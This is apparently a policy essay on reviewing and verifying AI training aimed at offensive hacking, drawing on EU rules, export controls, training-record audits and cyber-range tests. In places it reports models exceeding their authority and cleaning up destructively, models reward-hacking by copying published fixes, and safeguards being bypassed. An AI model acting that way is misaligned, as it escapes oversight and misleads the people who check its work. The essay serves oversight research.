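An official could find a flagship model's objective, data and tests in one file, but might not see it until after the model's release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must maintain the file and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, adds that national authorities can also request it and that some open-source models are exempt. Nobody has to approve the file before training starts, but officials get some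 earlier warning of the biggest projects. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that a provider must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will belong to the most advanced class.

The duties don't apply to most small projects. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a model that only takes over Linux machines would probably not count. The definition also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A group that retrains a model and offers it to nobody would have no file to hand over.

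Where the duties do apply, the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever its headquarters are.

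The Commission intends to start with technical discussions and to use these powers when those are not enough. It may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

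This arrangement helps a review of purpose mainly by letting the same officials read what a provider says it optimised for and then test the model. But Annex XI covers every kind of risk and has no entry for offensive cyber capability. A provider whose model became good at hacking because it got better at programming could truthfully give programming as the objective. A regulator would have to define offensive training to single it out.

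### Putting an offensive purpose into words

The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software were an attempt at such a definition. Human-rights advocates had been pressing governments to stop selling surveillance tools to repressive states. Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016) reports that British and French officials sought broad restrictions through conventional arms control, and that 41 countries, including the United States, agreed to them in 2013.

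The agreed definition of intrusion software had two parts. The first, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, covered software "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. The second required the software either to extract or alter data or to change the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The exploit for the program with the 64-byte name field would qualify if its author had built it to get past the operating system's protections. It would qualify whether the author was a thief or the program's own security team, because the definition does not mention the owner's permission.

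Wiggin's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains that the restrictions applied to the equipment and software that people use to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to related technology. The drafters did not want to control exploits themselves. A model that writes exploits is closer to the tools they restricted than to an exploit, so these restrictions are a closer precedent for AI than a rule about malicious code would be.

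The US version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015), would have required exporters applying for a licence to submit a letter explaining what their product could technically do. An official could test that explanation against the product without relying on the exporter's account of its motives.

Many security researchers objected. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told the Bureau that the wording was overbroad and vague, would directly affect his research, and would damage American companies that defend computers. He thought the Bureau's published answers to common questions resolved neither the overbreadth nor the vagueness. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, argued that researchers prove a flaw is real with the same tools that others use to develop exploits for sale, and that the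 only difference between the results is that one has a price.

Privacy International interpreted the draft differently in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), maintaining that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. Both organisations campaign against abusive surveillance and had studied the text closely, yet they disagreed about whether it covered ordinary security research. A small research team without lawyers could hardly have known which reading was right, and might have dropped a harmless project to be safe.

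The Wassenaar members revised the text in December 2017 to exempt technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and to narrow the description of the controlled tools. The United States adopted its own controls in an October 2021 rule, which lets exporters send most of these items to most countries without a licence. This licence exemption excludes most government users in countries such as China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

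After eight years, the American rule therefore depended partly on the customer and partly on the expected use. Permission is a better test than technique because it distinguishes a hired tester from an intruder, but it is harder to apply to training. The company with the hospital project can show that it owns the mock network the model practises on, but nobody can yet list the networks where customers will use the finished model. A declaration could commit the company to sell only to users who prove they have permission, and the trusted access programmes could then check that promise.

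### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Even a good definition of offensive training would help a regulator only if dangerous models came from such training. Mythos Preview is the most important disputed case. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test by Anthropic in which the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," they write, attributing the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

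Some people outside Anthropic suspect that the company gave the model dedicated reinforcement learning on attack and defence. This is speculation without inside information, but it is plausible. A computer can easily check whether an attack worked, and open-source software offers almost unlimited practice. Anthropic already had simulated computers for training programming agents, and it could have converted hacking tests from its safety work into training tasks. The model also improved much more at hacking than in most other fields, and a sudden rise in one skill often follows training aimed at it.

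The two accounts have opposite consequences for review. If Anthropic's account is right, an honest declaration for Mythos Preview would have stated the aim of making a model better at programming and reasoning, and an examiner looking for offensive objectives would have found none. The declaration could still have promised to test the model's hacking ability, but then the tests would have revealed the danger, rather than the stated objective.

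If dedicated training produced the skills, the developer would have had to declare the hacking tasks, and an examiner could have set conditions before the run began. But the skills would also be easier to reproduce, because other developers could build similar tasks and use them to retrain an open-weight model without the computing needed to train a flagship model from scratch. Examining objectives would then work better on large companies, while more of the danger would come from people who declare nothing.

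### Evidence from later models

Anthropic has since been more explicit about what it left out of training. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. It similarly said that any cyber skill in Sonnet 5, a less capable model, probably came from general ability and not from targeted training.

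These three declarations have nearly the same content, but the results in the table are very different. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and the table includes Mythos 5 for comparison. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Each model had 410 attempts. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with several dependent stages.

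| Model | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 24.4% |
| Opus 5 | 99 | 33.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 132 | 47.0% |

Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards off. An examiner who sorted the first three models by declared objective would have treated them alike. But Opus 5 built 99 complete exploits, while Sonnet 5 built none. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 131 in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8.

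The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview of attacking small, weakly secured company networks from the inside. It completed one such attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no defenders responding, so the result doesn't extend to well-guarded companies. Still, the result means that a promise to avoid cyber training would be a poor reason for a regulator to exempt a model from testing.

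These results support Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview, since they suggest that general improvement can greatly increase a model's ability to build exploits. But the support is partly circular because it depends on Anthropic's description of how it trained Opus 5, which outsiders cannot check any more easily than the original claim. Opus 5 also learned partly from synthetic data generated by other models, which Anthropic does not name in that description. If they included a model skilled at hacking, Opus 5 could have gained some of that skill without anyone setting a cyber task.

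The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could favour the other explanation, specific training, because the gap is concentrated in exploit-building while the two models are comparable on many general tests. On a test using open-source programs, they were almost equally good at finding flaws, with Opus 5 causing at least a crash in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. But Opus 5 took full control of the program's execution in only four cases, against 13 for Mythos 5.

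Epoch AI found the same concentration in Mythos Preview. By combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, it estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws was less clear, because companies were also spending much more to look for them.

Neither pattern proves that Anthropic used dedicated training. Building exploits may require more of some general ability that Mythos has and ordinary tests don't measure well. Anthropic may also have weakened Opus 5 by removing security tasks that normal programming training would include. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 doesn't help much because it doesn't list the training tasks in its general account, which mentions a mix of internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "substantial post-training".

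### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be a dated list of the training environments, showing how many attempts the model made in each. If thousands of tasks rewarded Mythos Preview for breaking into software, the claim about general improvement would be hard to defend. If the list contained only ordinary programming and reasoning tasks, the suspicion that the model was trained specifically for hacking would be wrong.

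Anthropic has records that could help an examiner. Its risk report on Mythos Preview describes checking training environments before use, mainly for ways to cheat the score and for instructions that did not match what the score rewarded. Anthropic also checked separately for tasks that might encourage a model to seek power, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring tasks by hand. A similar search for hacking tasks would be a modest addition. The public report omits some details to protect intellectual property, so an examiner would probably need confidential access.

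Developers save copies of a model during training, and testing these copies would provide a second kind of evidence. An examiner could give several copies the same exploit-building test and see when the score rose. A sharp rise during a block of security tasks would suggest that those tasks caused it. The strongest experiment would be to repeat part of the training without them and compare the results, although this could be very expensive for a flagship model.

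The parties might still disagree about which tasks count as hacking training. Rewarding a model for writing an input that crashes a program, so that it can then repair the fault, is normal software engineering, but it is also most of the work of finding a vulnerability. Anthropic could sincerely say that it did not explicitly train a model to hack, while an outsider could look at the same list of tasks and count many of them as hacking training. "Explicitly" could mean that no task involved security, or only that nobody intended to teach the model to hack.

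A declaration form would therefore need its own definition of a cyber task. The definition could cover any task whose score rises when the model makes software do something its owner has not authorised, even in a simulation. Crashing a program to fix it would probably count, and the developer would explain the repair in the next entry. Many honest programmers would have to file declarations, but the form would remove the ambiguity that makes the Mythos dispute so hard to resolve.

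### Honest objectives that look like attacks

Some protective projects would look alarming on such a form. Early users inside Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes exceeded its authority to finish a job. In response, the company added training environments that tempted the model to give itself more access than it should have, or to clean up destructively, and penalised it when it did. In some versions the misbehaviour had already happened, and the model learned to disclose it.

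An examiner who searched declarations for "privilege escalation" would find both this project, which punished the behaviour in training, and the $121 model, which was trained to take over Linux machines. To tell them apart, the examiner would have to read what the training rewards, so a declaration that named only the subject would not be enough.

Developers of safeguards also need dangerous material. Anthropic trained the classifiers that protect Opus 5 on a collection of forbidden cyber conversations, then expanded the collection with attacks that automated red-teamers had invented. The same collection would help someone trying to get past the classifiers. Its purpose is clear from the model trained on it, which blocks requests and doesn't write exploits.

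The hardest cases are projects in which the defender has to build a real attacker. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs flaws automatically. It might use two scores:

- The attacking model scores 1 if its exploit takes control of the faulty program, and 0 otherwise.
- The repairing model scores 1 if the exploit fails against its new version and the program still passes its ordinary tests, and 0 otherwise.

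The company needs a working exploit to calculate the second score. Published exploits are enough at first, but the repairing model may learn to stop only familiar attacks. To keep improving that model, the company also has to train a better attacker. Malikussaid and Sutiyo applied this reasoning to their simulated industrial plants.

Refusing every declaration that includes an attacking model would prevent this kind of defence. The examiner should ask what will happen to the attacking model once the repairing model is ready. The company might delete it, keep it on isolated computers for the next round, or sell it to testing firms. These plans carry very different risks, and they are specific enough for the examiner to check later. Even deletion doesn't remove all the danger, because the repairing model may also be able to attack. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements that made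 Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities made it better at exploiting them.

### How much a stated purpose is worth

People who run finished models have good reason to distrust users' stated purposes. A user can claim to be a student, a security tester or the owner of a website, and can try another story if the first one fails. GTG-1002 told Claude a story of this kind.

Companies have responded partly by looking at features that are harder to misrepresent. Opus 5 will search source code for flaws for any user, but it normally refuses to search compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often do not. The rule also blocks some honest users, such as a defender who needs to examine a suspicious program that arrived without source code, but it doesn't depend on what users say about their purpose.

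The argument against trusting users applies to a training declaration if the examiner does nothing except read it. In an invented example, 1,000 companies declare security training and ten of them intend to sell the result to criminals. All 1,000 write that their purpose is defensive. The examiner began with odds of one in 100 that any given company was malicious, and after reading the forms the odds are the same. In general,

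odds after the statement = odds before × (chance that a malicious developer makes it ÷ chance that an honest one does)

where the odds are those of malice against honesty. A statement that everybody makes multiplies the odds by one.

Now suppose the form also requires a signed agreement from the owner of every system on which the company will use the model, and an outside check that the model repairs the flaws it finds. Nine in ten honest companies can supply these, and only two of the ten malicious ones can fake them. The 893 companies that pass include two malicious ones, or about one in 450. Of the 107 that fail, eight are malicious, or about one in 13. A closer look at those 107 would be worthwhile, but it would delay 99 honest companies, some of them probably new firms without customers yet.

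A developer is better placed than a user to supply evidence of its purpose. It files one declaration for a project that may last for months, under the name of someone who can be held responsible. It also produces more material to check against that declaration, including the data, the scores and the finished model. A developer can be fined if the law allows it and an examiner proves that a statement was false, just as the EU can fine companies for misleading answers to its requests, while a user in a conversation risks little more than a closed account.

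In other respects a training declaration is less reliable than a user's explanation. A request to a model produces one answer, but training produces a model that can later be used for many other purposes. The company with the hospital project could declare its intentions truthfully and then go bankrupt, sell the model to a less careful buyer, or have the weights stolen.

A sincere developer can also be wrong about its own training. Anthropic tries not to score the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because doing so might train the model to disguise its thinking. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed that reasoning to the scoring programs in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning attempts. The same error affected two earlier models. If Anthropic had declared beforehand that it would not score the models' reasoning, its statement would have been sincere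 but false, and an examiner who read only the declaration would not have found out.

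## Reviewing the training data and environments

Anthropic accidentally scored Mythos Preview's reasoning, and a record of what the scoring programs received would have revealed the mistake. Training records can therefore correct a sincere developer's account of its training. They also constrain a dishonest developer, who can easily rewrite a statement of purpose but cannot change what training rewards without getting a different model.

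### What a score strengthens

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

Suppose a model tries 16 times to crash a faulty program and succeeds four times. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, so it is 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. The training program then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely, whatever the developer's reasons for training the model.

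If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A developer who wanted a project to look harmless could therefore pad the task list with easy programming exercises that the model always solves. An examiner should ask which tasks changed the model, as well as which were on the list.

A scoring rule can also reward behavior its designers did not want. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of electric cars and consumer electronics, gives an example in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its technical report on a family of general-purpose models. Models that had to repair old software sometimes found the published repair online and copied it. The software passed its tests, so the models earned full marks for cheating. Xiaomi found the problem in records of what the models did, and an examiner who read only the scoring rule would have missed it.

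### Cyber tasks inside a general model

Xiaomi's stated objective for MiMo-V2.6 was to make its models better general agents by using much more reinforcement learning. Programming made up 68% of the tasks, and most of the rest involved visual design or using software tools. Cyber tasks made up 4%. In each of these, the model received a real program with a known flaw and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. An attempt counted only if the program crashed in the right way and place, because a complex program may have dozens of unrelated faults that also make it crash. Xiaomi calls writing such inputs a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies exploit development and privilege escalation.

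An examiner who read only the objective would have had no reason to ask about hacking. Yet each of the run's 30 steps used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so if the share of cyber tasks stayed at 4%, each model made about 30,000 attempts at them.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of the two main models, scored 94.0 on CyberGym, up from its predecessor's 40.0. CyberGym's tasks are nearly the same kind as the cyber tasks used in training. Those training tasks rewarded only a crash, but Pro's score also rose from 0.2 to 17.8 on ExploitGym, where a model has to take control of a system. Claude Fable 5 scored 28.4 on that test. The cyber tasks probably do not explain all of these gains, because Xiaomi changed much else between the two versions, and the score on a test of long programming jobs also rose, from 19.0 to 71.9.

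Xiaomi also ran a narrower experiment on a 9-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples MiMo generated. Further reinforcement learning, solely on about 1,000 cyber tasks, raised its score on Xiaomi's own cyber test from 31.3 to 47.0. The test used the same type of task as the training, so the result does not show that the model became better at complete attacks. Xiaomi also does not report how the model would have scored after the same amount of training on ordinary programming tasks.

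Anyone can download the weights of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) dates the release to September, and Xiaomi's Hugging Face page, *MiMo-V2.6*, lists both main models and the small one. Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) reports that the Pro model was then the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Xiaomi also released the roughly one thousand cyber tasks and the rules for scoring them.

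The technical report, which followed in October, explains at length how Xiaomi kept its models from cheating during training but describes no safeguard against people misusing the models' cyber skill. A reviewer who first learned of the cyber tasks from the report would have been too late to ask for one.

### What a reviewer would ask for

The table lists five things a reviewer could request before a run, with Xiaomi's published account as an example of the answers.

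| Request | What the answer can reveal | Xiaomi's answer for MiMo-V2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the data, including other models | Skills that the task list does not show | A public collection of flaws for the cyber tasks; specialised "teacher" models later |
| Types of task | How far into an attack the training goes | Triggering a known flaw |
| What earns a high score | The behaviour that training strengthens | The right crash in the right place |
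| Share of the run | Whether hacking is a main aim or a side skill | 4% of reinforcement-learning tasks |
| Safeguards on the result | Who could misuse the skill, and who could stop them | None described, and the weights are public |

The developer should list every model whose output enters the training and say what each one learned. Xiaomi, for example, trained its models further after the main run with guidance from teacher models that it had specialised for different tasks. If a teacher had learned to hack in a separate run, a declaration covering only the final model's own tasks would omit this.

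Any reported share of cyber training data needs a defined unit. Before its reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter model learned from a large set of examples in which cyber material made up 14% of all tokens, but 18% of the tokens the model was learning to produce. A developer free to choose the unit would report the smaller figure. Exact counts should take little extra work, because the software for a large run may already keep them. Xiaomi's software, for example, sets a target for each data source and counts accepted attempts toward it.

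Investigators would want the same records after a crime. *FALC* (2026), a framework for AI forensics, treats training a model with a malicious goal as a crime to investigate. It covers what the model does, why it behaves that way and whether someone intended the behaviour. A thousand tasks that reward crashes are good evidence that a developer wanted the model to cause crashes, but much weaker evidence of what the developer planned to do with the model.

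### Attack and defence lessons from the same flaws

Reviewers can learn even less about purpose from a list of data sources. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, describe two models they trained from the same open model with 80 billion parameters, one to carry out authorised attacks and the other to find and repair flaws.

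Their software turns the record of a known flaw into two training examples, one for attack and one for defence. In the pair they print, the flaw let visitors to a web application read private files. The attack example shows how to recognise the application, confirm the flaw and check whether simple filters would stop an attacker. The defence example explains the cause, supplies corrected code and shows how to find past attempts in the application's logs.

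A reviewer who saw only the list of flaws could not tell which model a company was training. The finished examples are easy to tell apart, so the reviewer should ask for a random sample of them. The reviewer also needs to know the proportions of attack and defence examples. Dahiya and colleagues write that the attack model's training "emphasizes" attack examples, which does not specify how many defence examples it also included. They put the number of examples in the tens of thousands in one place and mention hundreds of thousands in another. A declaration would need an exact count for each model.

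The printed attack example begins with a user who wants to test an authorised laboratory system. This wording is poor evidence of purpose because the technique works equally well on the same software outside the laboratory.

The company had an ordinary commercial reason to build the attack model. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs, and customers who test their own systems need a model that completes the work. The defence model wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless code samples, the lowest rate of the seven models in that test. Dahiya and colleagues argue that one model cannot be optimised for both roles, but they report no separate test of whether the defence model can attack. They promise to publish the five web applications they used for testing but do not mention releasing either model's weights.

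Reading samples takes time, so a regulator would want software to screen the data first. But researchers have found that customers can evade the data screening used by fine-tuning services, which retrain a company's model on data the customer supplies. Automated screening can help a reviewer decide what to read, but a clean result should not count as approval.

### Checking the declaration against the run

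A reviewer also has to know that the developer used the data it submitted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector must confirm both that the declared computing did what the developer claims and that the developer did no undeclared computing elsewhere. Most technical methods deal only with the declared computing.

The easiest evidence to collect is the logs that training software already writes, which record scores, timings and costs. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reports that Xiaomi showed some of this data live on a public web page while MiMo-V2.6 was training. But the developer controls its own logs, and a rising reward curve looks much the same whether the model is learning to design websites or to crash programs.

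Small details are harder to fake because they have to agree with other records. Xiaomi reports that the computers running the cyber tasks crashed between steps 15 and 16 of the smaller model's training, interrupting the run. An examiner could check a report like this against records kept by the people who maintained those computers.

Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that an examiner can test, give stronger evidence. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would take up about 2 terabytes, so copies from all 30 steps would take up about 60. Storing them would cost little compared with the $2.62 million that Xiaomi spent on the run, but developers often have no reason to keep them. Dahiya and colleagues kept only the latest checkpoint to save space, which would rule out any later check that relied on earlier ones. A rule requiring the copies would have to be in place before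 training began.

**Proof of training data.** *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the term "training transcript" for the data, settings and checkpoints of a training run. An examiner could repeat the whole run from the transcript, but this would take as much compute as the original. A developer might also construct a false transcript that leads to the same final weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests that need less computation. The developer first computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. This code determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later swaps in a harmless dataset, the code changes, and the order it produces no longer fits the saved checkpoints.

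Their other main test relies on the fact that a model predicts an example slightly better just after training on it:

memorisation of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on that example

If the average error is 3.0 and the error on a declared example is 2.8, the memorisation is 0.2. The examiner calculates this at several checkpoints. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the example's place in the declared order and then slowly fade. If there is no jump, the developer probably did not train on that example when it claimed to.

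With 1% of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting any retraining. The largest model Choi and colleagues tried had 1 billion parameters, about a thousandth of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's size.

The memorisation test cannot find data the developer leaves out of the declaration, because the examiner has no example to test. Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% programming code to one stretch of training. The memorisation test did not detect it, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining that stretch exposed the addition. None of their tests would detect a modest addition to a few stretches.

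The protection against swapped datasets also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning suits cyber training so well. An examiner could partly fill it by rescoring a sample of saved attempts. This would be easy with Xiaomi's rule for cyber tasks, which gives the same answer every time and takes almost no computing. Rescoring would show that the declared rule produced the recorded scores, but not that the developer had saved every attempt.

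**Sampled re-computation.** Retraining works best if the developer cannot predict which parts the examiner will choose. Under a scheme in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the developer commits to hashes of its records, and the examiner picks the parts to check afterwards. The developer then hands over only the data for those parts. If every retrained part that contains undeclared data gives itself away,

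chance of catching the developer = 1 − (1 − f)^k

where f is the share of the run that contains undeclared data and k is the number of parts the examiner retrains. Suppose a developer hides cyber training in 4% of a run that it has saved in 1,000 parts. Retraining ten parts would catch it about a third of the time. A 95% chance would require a little over 70 parts, or about 7% of the cost of the original run.

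The examiner also needs similar hardware and must tolerate small differences, because even two runs by an honest developer never end with exactly the same weights. A careful cheater might stay within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem, so this method is not ready to use against a determined state or company.

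An inspector auditing the developer on site could choose files at random, watch staff retrain part of the run and question employees separately. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many employees know about a violation and how well those employees lie. The researchers also propose security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use. These could reveal undeclared work, but many do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt at evasion.

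Baker and colleagues' proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for months. A regulator could not send inspectors to every company that retrains a small model, but it could audit a random share of them. Biology's 2026 policy allows the same for negative declarations.

### Trade secrets and the risk of a central archive

Developers have good reasons to resist such checks. Rivals could copy a successful set of tasks and scores, and the data may include personal information that the law protects. Choi and colleagues designed tests that require the developer to give the examiner its data, weights and code. They suggest that a developer might instead submit only hashes, and supply the matching files on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks.

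*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between states, in which a trusted data centre would ideally report only whether the declared work was correct. It warns that this would be difficult to secure in practice. In some futures, the information would be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons.

A regulator that collected every company's cyber tasks would create another danger, because anyone who stole the tasks and their automatic graders could use them to retrain any open-weight model for hacking. Xiaomi's experiment with a small model suggests that even a thousand tasks can make a difference.

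A private collection of training tasks could be more dangerous than the tasks Xiaomi has already published. Dahiya and colleagues found more than 100 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects and reported them to the owners. If a company turned such flaws into training tasks before anyone had fixed them, its collection would contain working attacks on software still in use.

It would be safer to leave the data with the developer, under a legal duty to preserve it. The regulator would keep only the declaration and the hashes, which a thief could not use to train a model, and would examine samples on the developer's premises. A dishonest developer could still delete the files and claim it was an accident. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a party has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. The regulator could presume the same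 of a developer whose files are missing.

### Leaving cyber material out

A model may still become good at building exploits even if a reviewer asks its developer to drop the cyber tasks. Anthropic says it avoided such tasks when training Opus 5, but the model still gained this skill.

Xiaomi came closest to a controlled comparison when it trained its 9-billion-parameter model on cyber tasks alone, and the model improved. This makes it plausible that dropping those tasks would lower a small model's score on similar problems. It does not show how much cyber skill a flagship model would still gain from programming tasks, which made up 17 times as large a share of MiMo-V2.6's tasks as cyber tasks did.

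Removing security material from pretraining would be a more thorough restriction, but the developer would have to decide what counts as security material. A published fix for a buffer overflow is ordinary source code, and it also shows where the flaw was. A model trained without such fixes would probably be worse at writing safe software, which would hurt the defenders the restriction is meant to protect.

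Anthropic has also experimented with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. The effect is hard to judge without an otherwise identical model for comparison. But customers cannot retrain Opus 4.7 to undo any reduction, because it is a closed model.

Omitting cyber tasks from training would weaken an open-weight model's attack ability only until somebody retrained it, which they could do with the tasks Xiaomi has published. Dahiya and colleagues used eight chips to turn an open model into an attack specialist. A reviewer could still require developers to omit cyber tasks if they want to publish a model's weights, but would have to measure how well the finished model attacks, both as released and after modest retraining.

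## Testing what the trained model can do

An evaluator measures how well a model attacks by giving it a system to break into and recording how far it gets. The evaluator does not need to know what the developer intended, so the test works as well on a model that learned to hack by accident as on one whose developer hid its purpose. But the score depends heavily on the target, the harness and how long the model is allowed to try.

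### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

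Other tests, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, require the model to reproduce or exploit flaws that people have already found in real software. Scoring is reliable because the evaluator knows the right answer, but the answer may also have been in the model's training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39.0% after OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but either way, the perfect score on the old version was weak evidence of how the model would handle software that nobody had yet repaired.

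An attacker also has to combine many steps, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

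The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a second range that involves attacking industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

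With only ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six. Even the lower figure is worrying because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, although in a real company the first failure might alert somebody.

Epoch AI found that some people wrongly thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were relying on tests of the earlier version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. A regulator that approved a model based on a test would therefore have to record exactly which version the evaluators had tested, and repeat the test if the developer trained the model further.

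Both ranges were easier than most real networks. The model started with access to an undefended network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The late-2026 results

Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into, was AISI's attempt at a more realistic test. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

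The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would achieve this only about 7% of the time. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and repeating the attack would not correct for an error that every run shared. There was also no security team watching, whereas employees at a real company would have had most of a day to notice a typical attack and disconnect the affected machines.

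The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in other ways. In its FrontierCyber test, a model tries to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The figures below, except the Zero Energy results, come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
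| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 finished runs |

The gain is large on every test except the Elite challenges, which neither model could solve. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a rule based on a model reaching the "Hard" level could be misleading about what the model can do. AISI has noticed something similar in its own tests, where models easily complete some tasks that people find hard but struggle with others that people do quickly.

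AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the Zero Energy results show what someone might get by stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. An ordinary customer would get much less. OpenAI tests the safeguards separately, and in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why a test gives a minimum

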